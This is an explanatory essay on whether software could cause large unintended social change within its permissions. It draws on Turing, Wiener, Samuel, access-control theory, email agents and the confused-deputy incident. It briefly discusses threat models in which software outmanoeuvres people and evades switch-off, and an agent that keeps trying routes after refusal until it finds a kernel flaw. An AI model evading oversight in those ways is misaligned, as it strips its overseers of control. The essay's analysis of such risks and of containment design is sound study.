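# Could software transform a society by accident while staying within its permissions?

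## What are the boundaries of a software system?

People have long disagreed about whether a computer can cause a social upheaval while keeping to its intended inputs, outputs and permissions. Some hold that it can't unless someone reprograms it, while others hold that its permitted actions are enough once people act on its output.

Milton Mueller, who studies information technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued a version of the first case. In a 2023 essay for the Internet Governance Project, he wrote that a machine has no motives of its own, that people give it its goals, that it would have to be alive to act against its program, and that it has an off switch. According to Georgia Tech, he added in a later paper that people can reprogram a machine that does something wrong, and that a data center alone has no robots to carry out its commands and cannot maintain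 itself.

*What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) lists five conditions. The software can influence the world, either directly or through people (such as by psychological pressure). It has some route to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans. It works in ways people might fail to understand or anticipate. It can foresee and counter what they do. It acts fast or quietly enough that nobody switches it off in time. Wood chose the word "software" over "AI" because nobody denies that software exists, or that it does harm when it has bugs, wrong settings or gaps in its specification. His subject was catastrophe, though, and a slow change that nobody resists would not require the last two conditions, which describe a system that outmanoeuvres people.

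The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mueller accepts that an autonomous weapon can get out of control and kill people unintentionally, as a train or a car can, but he objects to blaming the machine. The two sides still disagree about how far such an accident can go before somebody corrects it, and how much a machine can cause through the people around it.

### The basic terms

An interface is the set of inputs a system accepts and outputs it can produce. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift controller. It receives button presses and signals from a sensor at each floor, and it can switch a motor on or off and set its direction. If a passenger gets tired of waiting and walks away, that matters to whoever runs the building, but the controller has no input that registers it.

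A permission is a right, which the surrounding system records and enforces, to perform a given operation on a given object directly. For example, a hotel's lock system records that the guest in room 412 may open door 412 until Sunday. A credential is a secret, such as a key or an access token, that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. The hotel guest's credential is the key card. A lost card works for whoever finds it, because the lock doesn't check who is holding the card.

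A program's authority is wider than its permissions. It includes everything the program can bring about, either directly with its permissions or indirectly through other programs and people. A hotel guest who isn't permitted to enter the kitchen can still get a sandwich from it by calling room service. Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper on access control, *Paradigm Regained*, illustrates the same distinction with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without permission, and neither program has broken a rule. The paper considers only programs. When effects through people are also counted, a program's authority is much larger and much harder to limit.

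An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. An agent asked to find a free evening for four friends might read a calendar, write to two of the friends, wait, and write again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where the programmer fixes in code which operation can follow which. An agent's user typically states a goal, and the agent picks the operations as it gathers information.

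A tool call is an agent's request to run one named operation with given arguments. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a list of two dozen tools for working with a mailbox, including `search_threads`, `create_draft`, `send_message` and `trash_message`. To send a note to a landlord, the agent would call `send_message` with the landlord's email address and the text as arguments.

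An accident is harm that no designer, operator, user or attacker intended. A driver has an accident when the brakes fail, but not when he rams a gate on purpose. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes the everyday case for mail assistants, in which a message goes out with a mistake that the recipient finds before the sender does.

"Social revolution" has a strict meaning in the social sciences. According to Beck's *Revolutions Against the State*, the most influential definition is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's: a rapid, basic transformation of a society's state and class structures, carried through in part by revolts from below. In *France, Russia, China*, Skocpol counted only a handful of successful cases, the clearest of them in those three countries. By her definition, a program could at most help start a social revolution, because people have to carry out the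 revolt.

In the looser sense that better fits this dispute, a social revolution is a large and lasting change in the way many people live or work, or in who governs them and how. The spread of the private car was one example. Not every such change is harmful, so a social revolution "by accident" must be both unintended and damaging on that scale.

Skocpol's history is still relevant to the looser sense. In her account, societies "backed into" social revolutions, which nobody ever deliberately chose. Those revolutions were not accidents as defined above, since many people in them meant to do harm. But if she is right, a society can change from top to bottom without anyone having planned the result.

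### Solitaire

The first side of the dispute describes a machine limited to its *intended* permissions. Miller and Shapiro's best-known example shows that a program's actual permissions can go far beyond those. A game of solitaire needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks. On the widely used systems of the time, including Windows, Unix and Macintosh, it ran with all of its player's rights. It could have searched the player's email for interesting items and sold them on eBay without breaking any of the computer's rules. Miller and Shapiro stress that this was not a bug in the usual sense, because each operating system was working as specified.

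The example also works without malice. Suppose a bug in the game's save routine makes it save over the player's tax return. The computer allows this because the game runs with the player's permissions, which include overwriting that file.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Solitaire would need only its window, its clicks and one file. The game had far more than that, and nobody had reprogrammed anything to give it the extra permissions. Anyone who argues from a program's intended permissions therefore has to check the ones it actually holds.

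Even the intended set is hard to write down for an agent, whereas Solitaire's needs are known before anyone plays. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves open for public comment the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

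### Told, allowed, caused

Arguments about what software can do tend to shift between three boundaries: what people tell a system to do, what the surrounding system lets it do, and what effects its actions have on the world. The third boundary is the widest, and nobody enforces it.

An assistant that reads and sends email shows all three. Suppose a café manager has connected one to her Gmail account and types, "Tell the suppliers that Thursday's delivery moves to Friday."

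Her instruction covers one group of people and one fact. It also leaves a good deal open. Is the laundry a supplier? Does she mean this Thursday or every Thursday? The assistant has to settle such points or ask, and it may settle them wrongly. Nor does an instruction in words bind the software around the model. In its documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, Anthropic states that instructions shape what the model tries to do and do not change what the program allows. (Typing a new instruction is not reprogramming either, since it leaves the code and the model's learned parameters as they were.)

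The permissions she granted when she connected the assistant determine what it may do in the mailbox. Google offers a range of them, from editing labels to reading, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail, and advises developers to request the narrowest that will work. Google describes the narrowest permission for sending as "Send email on your behalf". This permission doesn't limit whom the assistant writes to or what it says, so the assistant could tell nine hundred customers that the café was closing on Friday, against her instruction, without exceeding its permission.

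Conversely, if she tells the assistant to permanently delete a conversation, but it has only Google's permission to read, compose and send, Google's servers will reject the request, however clear her instruction was. According to a UT Austin lecture slide, the advantage of such limits is that they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

These permissions are coarse, however. Suppose the manager wants an assistant that drafts replies and never sends them. Every permission in Google's list that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send, so something else has to prevent sending. The maker can leave the sending tool out of the interface or put it behind a permission gate, a checkpoint that allows a proposed action, refuses it or refers it to a person. By default, Anthropic's Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message, except in Auto mode.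 The TechRadar headline *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* suggests that users disagreed about whether they wanted to skip approval when that became possible in August 2026.

For years the software industry could treat permission to do something as nearly the same as an instruction to do it. Google said in November 2026 that its older interfaces served "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. An OAuth token is the credential an app presents to act on a user's account, and Google assumed that the user wanted whatever an app holding one was doing. That was reasonable when a person had just pressed a button, but it is a poor guess about an agent that has been choosing its own steps for an hour. Google is dropping the assumption for agents.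 Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from February 2027 agents must connect to Workspace through interfaces that require the user's confirmation for sensitive operations, such as sending email.

Now suppose the manager approves the message and the assistant tells the correct people the correct day. The bakery moves its van to Friday, and a driver loses his day off. The dairy, whose Friday round is full, drops the café as a customer. These effects occur outside Gmail, and the permissions Google records don't cover them. Formal models of access control have about the same limit. In Miller and Shapiro's model, devices on the boundary connect the computer to the outside world "by unexplained means".

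Jackson, writing about how engineers work out what a system is for, supplied some of the missing explanation. He separated three descriptions. The requirement, R, is the condition in the world that the customer wants. The specification, S, is what the machine must do at its interface. The environment assertion, E, is what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show that

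E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. For the café, R is that the milk arrives on Friday, S is that a message naming Friday goes to every address on the suppliers list, and E includes the belief that the dairy has room on its Friday round. That belief was false. The machine met its specification exactly and the milk did not come. Jackson put the general case more strongly: the hardware may perform correctly and the software may satisfy its specification, and the results may still be disastrous.

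He added that putting a machine to work can change its environment, sometimes in ways that are very hard to predict, and he named traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notorious cases. This complication matters more as a system spreads. One café's assistant does not change the town's habits, but if every business in town used one, people might stop reading routine mail carefully or let their own assistants answer it. The belief that a person reads each message would then be false.

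The two sides often don't contradict each other, because they are describing different boundaries. Mueller's claim that a machine cannot act against its program concerns what people told it to do, while his remark about the data center concerns what it can reach directly. The café's assistant moved a van indirectly, in the sense of Wood's first condition, because a dispatcher at the bakery read a message and believed it. But people in the chain can also break it, as the dairy could have done by telephoning to ask about another day. Mueller's essay relies heavily on this kind of control, which is spread over many people and maintained by prices, laws and institutions. How well it will work is an empirical question.

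### Four questions in one

Whether software could transform a society by accident while staying within its permissions is several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Mueller's point that machines follow their programs establishes most of the argument if an unaltered program cannot surprise its makers, because they would then know what they were releasing. The point is still true if such a program can surprise them, but it proves much less.

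A list of permissions a few lines long covers what the café's assistant can reach directly. The assistant can also reach things indirectly, through everyone who reads its messages, and it is not obvious that anybody could list everything it can reach that way.

Denying an assistant permission to delete mail permanently keeps it from destroying the archive, but it can still do harm within its permissions, such as by telling nine hundred customers that the café is closing.

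Another question is whether harm of this kind can grow to the scale of a society. When one café sends a wrong message, a few people lose a day's work and a phone call fixes the mistake. The same error from very many mailboxes on the same morning would be harder to fix, and people might never recognize a slow shift in who writes and who decides as an error at all. Wood's side has to show how an ordinary mistake grows from the first case into the others, and Mueller's side has to show what would stop it.

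## Can a program surprise its makers without being reprogrammed?

The claim that a machine does only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace made it in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In the next lines, which the Ethics and Public Policy Center (2005) reprints, she added that it could follow analysis but not anticipate any truths, and that its purpose was to make available "what we are already acquainted with".

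It is hard to deny that a machine needs orders, but this doesn't rule out surprises. Ruling them out requires the much stronger claim that a machine can only give back what people already know.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test. He thought the best version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". They did so because he would assume that two voltages were the same, forget that he had assumed it, and then find that the experiment came out wrong.

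Turing had a better answer than his own surprise, which a critic could put down to carelessness. He argued that people who expect no surprises from machines assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Nobody's mind works that way. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still have no idea what to play.

Turing had also put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. He could presumably have worked out the answers himself, since he had the program, but his challenge was to people who saw only its inputs and outputs, which is all that nearly everyone who uses software sees.

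Turing also distinguished two kinds of machine error. In an error of functioning, an electrical or mechanical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. In an error of conclusion, the machine works properly but types something false. His example was a program that generalizes from observations, which must sometimes reach false conclusions. Checking that the machine is running properly will not catch this kind of error.

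*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) treats the complaint that language models "only replicate patterns" as a version of Lovelace's objection, and replies that researchers are often surprised when a model picks out themes that human analysts had also found. This reply is weak because themes that people had already found are close to what Lovelace said a machine could supply.

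### The checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, cared less about whether machines were original than about what people inferred from the belief that they weren't. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected both the saying that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it" and the conclusion many people drew from it, that because people made the machine, they could step in at any time and change what it was doing.

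His main evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind gives each legal move *m* a score, such as

score(*m*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*m*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*m*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*m*)

where each *f* measures something about the resulting position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much it counts. The program plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games, works out which weights go best with winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and he concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

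This was less alarming than it sounds, because anyone could still have switched the computer off. Wiener's argument about time is stronger. He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine, but possibly not until long after it had finished. Having a switch isn't enough either, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease that can leave a patient with healthy muscles unable to stand because he no longer senses the position of his body.

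He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is slightly odd, since the owner would probably notice the bottles. But the factory did what he had asked and he could have switched it off, so only the consequences surprised him.

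Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known checkers program, and he thought Wiener was wrong. According to his paper on the program, it learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of things he thought mattered in the game, without specifying how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad.

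Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* in September 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* treats it as part of the computer industry's pushback against Wiener, but it is a real argument and deserves an answer whoever was paying its author. Going by the passages in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, it runs roughly as follows, with a final step added because the argument needs one if it is to rule out accidents:

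1. A machine does not work by magic and has no will.
2. Apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in.
3. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified.
4. It can do nothing of this kind until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
5. So it will not do anything that its programmer did not intend.

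Step 1 is true, and Wiener didn't need to deny it. He told stories about genies and a magic monkey's paw, but his point was that the magic in them grants a wish exactly as worded.

Step 2 is true of every program, including Samuel's, if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules, the list and the games played. It is false if "put in" covers only what the programmer had in mind, because Samuel did not know the right weights and his program found good ones. Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also too narrow, since it leaves out Turing's errors of conclusion.

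Step 3 has the same problem with the word "follow". The unsalable bottles followed from the factory owner's intentions by rules he had approved, but it would be strange to say he intended them. Step 4 is true but not very reassuring, because the instruction can be general and years old.

Step 5 fails because a programmer can supply everything that determines a result without foreseeing it, just as a student can accept the axioms of geometry without knowing the theorems.

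Samuel does not seem to have changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, on one of Wiener's earlier and calmer papers, he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". He may well have been right that machines have no will, but they don't need one to cause an accident.

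### Mueller's version

In his Internet Governance Project essay, Mueller argues that a machine would have to be alive to act against its program, because only living things have values or preferences. Samuel made a similar argument in 1960, based on will instead of life. For Mueller, a machine would count as alive only if it had physical autonomy, the ability to program itself, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. He thinks we are no closer than we were in 1950 to programs that can build and replicate what they need to exist.

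If all of this is right, it is a good argument against a robot rebellion but a weak one against accidents, because accidents don't require a machine to violate its program. A working program can follow its code exactly and still do things that horrify the person who wrote it.

Mueller comes close to granting that a program can surprise its makers without being reprogrammed. The people he blames for runaway weapons include designers who try to build in the laws of war but whose rules "don't work so well in certain situations". Those designers could be entirely to blame and still be astonished by what their weapons did.

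### Four things that can change

Four things about a system can change, apart from the new input it receives all day. One is its code, which people usually picture somebody editing when they say a machine would have to be reprogrammed before it did anything new. The café's email assistant has all four.

| What changes | Example | Is it reprogramming? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The maker releases a version that sorts the mail before answering it | Yes |
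| Learned parameters | The maker trains the model further, which alters the numbers it uses to turn input into output | Yes |
| Stored data or instructions | The manager saves a note that the egg farm needs two days' warning | No |
| Permissions | The manager lets the assistant read her calendar | No |

On these definitions, Samuel's program is not a clean example of surprise without reprogramming. Nobody edited the program while it learned, but its weights were learned parameters and they changed, so in effect it reprogrammed itself under rules that Samuel had written. Turing had expected something similar, writing that machines would soon modify their own programs after observing the results of their behaviour. Anyone who thinks a machine is safe until it is reprogrammed should therefore decide whether changes it makes to itself count as reprogramming.

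A language model with frozen parameters is a cleaner case. Its maker trains it, stops, and then runs the same model for every user. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes how such a model produces text. The input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, written *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. From these the model computes

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

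which is the probability, for each token in its vocabulary, that this token comes next. A separate rule then picks one. The software adds it to the string and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The rule may pick partly at random, but the random numbers come from a generator that is itself deterministic. In theory, then, the whole system is a deterministic machine, and the same code, parameters, text and starting point for the random numbers will always give the same answer.

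A frozen language model follows its program exactly, yet its behaviour varies enormously. With nothing changed but the text it receives, the same model can write to a bakery, translate a café's lease, and find a bug in the software that runs the café's till.

The text can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose the manager saves an instruction to be firm with suppliers who deliver late. Three weeks later a flood closes the road to the egg farm, the eggs are late, and the assistant sends the farmer a stern letter about reliability. The manager wasn't thinking of floods when she wrote the instruction, and the maker had never heard of the farm. The assistant sent the letter using the same code and parameters that had passed the maker's tests.

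More testing would help, but it can't cover every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Because the model is deterministic, its maker can find out what it does with any input the maker already has, but not with a letter the farmer hasn't written yet. Turing's surprises came from consequences he hadn't worked out. Here the maker also lacks some of the premises, which come from strangers after the product is on sale.

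An AI agent can also supply some of its own input. If the assistant keeps notes and wrongly records that the bakery closes on Fridays, it will read that note next week and plan around it. The error may last for months without any change to the model.

Changes to stored data don't have to be subtle to matter. In 2024, a faulty data file crashed millions of computers. A change of permissions, by contrast, can affect which of the assistant's requests succeed without changing what it attempts, as when the mail server accepts a request that it refused the day before.

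### Hardwiring

One response is to fix the important parts of a system so firmly that nothing can change them. In a 2012 online debate about "tool AI", meaning AI that only gives advice, one commenter suggested hardwiring an AI to be extremely naive about how easily it could manipulate its user. The commenter wrote that this might not be enough for safety but seemed a good start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher whose article had begun the discussion, objected to the word "hardwiring". He thought it made people imagine an instruction with extra force behind it, when a computer runs no line of a program more forcefully than any other and the programmer still has to know how to write the instruction.

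The debaters used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as an example. One of them proposed a patch that would move the light-squared bishop to safety whenever an opponent threatened it, without changing the rest of the program. Yudkowsky replied that Kasparov would thrash the patched machine as soon as he noticed. The patch would run exactly as written, and the machine would lose because of it. The other debater had already allowed that a patch like this might make an AI stupid and easy to manipulate, so they mostly agreed.

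The first commenter made a better point about protection, which was that some code is harder to modify than other code. Processors have privilege rings, levels of privilege that keep ordinary programs from altering the core of the operating system. Yudkowsky asked which ring would hold the part of the AI that chooses what to say to the user. The commenter answered that choosing what to say is nearly everything in the AI that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky replied that this was the problem with rings, because the part that most needs protecting doesn't fit into any of them.

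Another reply in the discussion made the problem more precise with a hypothetical AI in which one part predicts the results of each action and another part, in the most protected ring, scores those predictions. If the predicting part changes so that it predicts good results for bad actions, the scoring part will approve them, even though nobody has changed the protected code.

Rings still have some use. A third participant compared them to a lid over a dangerous button. If a hand slips once in a hundred movements, and the slips are independent, someone will open the lid and press the button by mistake only once in ten thousand tries. Yudkowsky agreed that such precautions were wise on top of a design that was already sound, and objected only to relying on them as the main guarantee. The commenter who had proposed hardwiring said they had claimed only that it was a good start.

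That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Accidental slips may well be, but if a system wrongly concludes that it should press the button, the same mistake will lead it to open the lid.

A later participant pointed out that engineers could make code unchangeable by putting it in read-only memory. Even then, they could not be sure that it would have the expected effect in a very complicated system, or that the system would run it at all. The participant also doubted that the line between code and data was clear enough to build on, and asked whether a human brain contains any code or only data.

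Language models blur that line. Their parameters are numbers that the code reads as data, yet they determine most of what the model does. The manager's note about late suppliers is also data, and it works as an instruction. The four-part table helps track who can change what, but it is a poor guide to how much a change will matter, since one saved sentence can alter the assistant's letters more than a new version of its code does.

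Whether a machine can do something new without being reprogrammed depends on what counts as reprogramming. If reprogramming means changing the code or the parameters, the flood letter shows that a machine can. If it also includes changing the text that the model reads, the answer may be no, but then everyone who emails the café is reprogramming its assistant.

A program can surprise its makers without being dangerous. Samuel's program surprised its author, but it could only move pieces on a checkerboard. In a discussion of the online essay *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member at MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from AI, argued that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs. Someone could list every move in advance and check that none would hurt anybody. The essay's author thought that what mattered was narrow training, not the number of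 outputs. On either view, the worst result of a surprising chess move is that somebody loses a game. A surprise from the café's assistant could do more harm because the assistant sends email.

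## How does a computer decide what a program may reach?

The harm a surprising program can do depends on what it can reach. On most computers, the operating system controls that access by deciding on each request separately. Suppose the café manager starts her tax program, and it tries to open last year's return.

### Opening a file

The tax program cannot read the disk by itself. It runs in the processor's user mode, which blocks any instruction that would operate a device or change which parts of memory the program can use. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a more powerful supervisor mode. According to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco (2026), user code cannot change its own mode directly, and this restriction makes it possible to keep programs apart.

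The tax program therefore has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. MIT's *OS design* (2025), another set of lecture notes, traces one in xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The program supplies the file's name, the kind of access it needs, and a number for the operation, which is 15 for opening a file. It then runs an instruction called `ecall`, which switches the processor to supervisor mode and, in the same step, jumps to a fixed place in the kernel's code. The program can't change that place. If it could, it could start the kernel just past the permission check.

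The kernel then follows the name from folder to folder until it finds the file, and checks the file's permissions. On Linux these include nine bits, in three sets of three. According to CS50's *path resolution*, a page of the Linux manual, the kernel uses the first set if the program is running as the file's owner, the second if it belongs to the file's group of users, and the third for everybody else. In each set, one bit allows reading, one writing, and one running the file as a program. Because the kernel uses only one set, an owner who has removed her own right to read a file cannot read it, even if every other user can.

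When a program asks for a file, it gives the file's name, and the system adds the program's identity. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) shows why this matters with an imaginary system whose programs can only send each other messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system puts the sender's number at the front. The sender controls everything in the message except that number, so it cannot pass for another program.

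If the check fails, the tax program gets an error. If it succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, which Debian's *OPEN(2)* defines as a small, nonnegative integer. If that integer is 3, the program then reads the file by giving the kernel 3 instead of the file's name. Programs can't forge these numbers, according to the University of San Francisco's *exec, File Descriptors, and fork* (2026), because the kernel looks each one up in a table that it keeps for that program alone. If the tax program tries to read from 7 and its table has nothing open under 7, the request fails.

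Programs that run as user 0, the administrator's account, are the one large exception, because they normally hold a privilege that overrides nearly all of these checks. The Linux man-pages' *path resolution* page lists only one limit on this privilege, which is that it doesn't let a program execute a file that nobody has permission to execute.

### Rings

User mode and supervisor mode are the simplest case of privilege rings. Schroeder and Saltzer, in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, described a fuller version for Multics, a shared computer system that MIT developed with Honeywell. Each running program has *r* rings, with numbers from 0 to *r* − 1. If *P*(*n*) is the set of things the program can do in ring *n*, then

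*P*(*m*) ⊆ *P*(*n*) whenever *m* > *n*

so ring 0 is the most powerful and each ring further out can do the same or less. Multics had eight.

A program can move outward at any time, because that only gives up power. It can move inward only through one of a few fixed locations in a program's code, which Schroeder and Saltzer called gates. (These are unrelated to the permission gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions.) The code behind the gate then completely controls how the program uses the extra power. The `ecall` instruction works the same way, with the kernel behind the gate.

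People have good engineering reasons to trust a machine's limits. The processor applies the same test to every program, whether it is a tax calculator or a language model, and if the kernel has no bugs, the program's cleverness or persistence makes no difference. Kernels do have bugs, however. MIT teaches students to assume that ordinary programs are malicious and that kernel developers are competent and well-meaning, but it also warns them that any kernel bug may let an attacker in.

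### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of experts thought the US Air Force would need before it could rely on such checks. The panel's central idea was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must run on every attempt, because it can't restrict a program that bypasses it, and it must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise people couldn't know whether it met the other two requirements.

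Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not pass. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but when a program called the operating system, most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Anderson thought that every other commercial system of the time had similar faults.

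The standard has not become easier to meet. Linux now has tens of millions of lines of source code, although no single computer runs most of them. The US standards agency NIST still lists a reference monitor in its catalogue of security controls, in almost the same wording as in 1972. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the control is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls an organisation starts from. Probably few operating systems in everyday use could meet the standard.

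A flaw in the monitor matters less for accidents than for attacks. Anderson complained that the designers of his day had never imagined a hostile user and had built their controls to contain accidents or errors. Even a flawed monitor can contain accidents fairly well, because a buggy game is unlikely to hit on the one flaw in a kernel by chance. A program that tries another route each time the system refuses it falls somewhere between an accident and an attack, since it may find a flaw that nobody wanted it to look for.

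### The access matrix

A year before Anderson's study, Lampson described a general form of the monitor's list, a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each program (more exactly, for each set of powers a program can run with) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the operations the program may perform on the object. Here is an access matrix for three programs and four objects on the manager's laptop.

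| | Saved game | Tax return | Printer | Backup disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitaire | read, write | none | none | none |
| Tax program | none | read, write | print | none |
| Backup program | read | read | none | write |

If *A*(*p*, *o*) is the cell for program *p* and object *o*, the system allows operation *x* exactly when

*x* ∈ *A*(*p*, *o*)

When the backup program asks to read the tax return, the request succeeds because "read" is in the cell. A request to write to the tax return fails, so a bug in the backup program can ruin the backups but can't damage the original.

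The table can change while the computer is running. Under Lampson's rules, a program that owns an object can add entries to that object's column. Each entry has a flag that records whether its holder may pass the access on. Lampson wanted the flag because an untested program might otherwise give access away carelessly.

Real systems store only the filled cells of the table, by column or by row. On a computer with 300 programs and a million files, the whole table would have 300 million cells, nearly all of them empty.

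Storing the table by column gives each object an access control list, which records who may do what to it. The list for the tax return has two entries: the tax program may read and write, and the backup program may read. Linux's nine permission bits are a very short list of this kind.

If the computer stores the table of permissions by row, each program has a set of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The backup program would hold three capabilities, for reading the saved game, reading the tax return and writing to the backup disk.

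Most systems combine access lists and capabilities. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the file's list once and returns a descriptor, which then works much like a capability. Lampson described this arrangement in 1971 and expected it to save effort, because checking a list is likely to take more work than using a capability.

Since both methods record the same cells, it is easy to think that they are equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that in practice they are not. An access control list has to name the parties on it, and running programs come and go too quickly for anybody to keep such a list up to date. Designers therefore put people's accounts on the lists. On a laptop that works this way, all three programs run as the manager, and the three rows collapse into one:

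| | Saved game | Tax return | Printer | Backup disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the manager runs | read, write | read, write | print | read, write |

This is why a game of solitaire can save over a tax return.

### What to put in the cells

The matrix doesn't help anyone decide how to fill it in. Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles for designing protection, which they described as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of them are most directly relevant to accidents.

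"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends giving each program and user only the access their job requires. This principle, called least privilege, is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he can't print the list of everyone on the flight. If the police ask him for the list, he has to send them to a manager. He can still cancel the wrong person's booking, because his job requires the power to cancel bookings.

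Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including while a system is starting up, recovering from a crash or undergoing maintenance. Linux doesn't fully follow this principle for open files. If the manager removes permission to read the tax return at noon, a program that opened it at eleven can usually go on reading, because Linux checked the permission bits when it opened the file. The descriptor even keeps working after someone deletes the file's name, according to CS50's *open, openat, creat*. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, but they also recognised that cutting somebody off in the middle of a task can do damage.

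Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that nobody has expressly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which never lets anyone in from the street. The argument for the rule is that people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly refused than when it is wrongly allowed. If a restaurant manager forgets to give her accountant access to a file, he will telephone, but if she forgets to keep the dishwasher out of the payroll, she may never find out.

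Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, and so does a nuclear weapon that fires only when two different people give the correct command. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no single accident is then enough to cause a breach. This protection works only if the two people's mistakes are independent.

### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known accident with permissions happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* and says he changed only inessential details.

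Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the directory, which also contained BILL, the file of billing records.

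One day a customer gave BILL as the name of the file for the debugging information. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy doesn't say what the customer intended. Later writers usually describe the incident as a trick, but a customer who typed the name innocently would have destroyed the same file.

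It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It couldn't refuse to write files outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write files in SYSX, because some people had a right to put files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the debugging code was written. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the debugging code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its new permission, which made the code wrong even though nobody had changed it.

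Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not keep their permissions separate. It had the company's permission to write statistics and the customer's permission to write debugging output. When it tried to open a file, it could not specify which permission it was using, so the operating system accepted either.

Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of permission. But some programs needed more than two, and some permissions covered things other than files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

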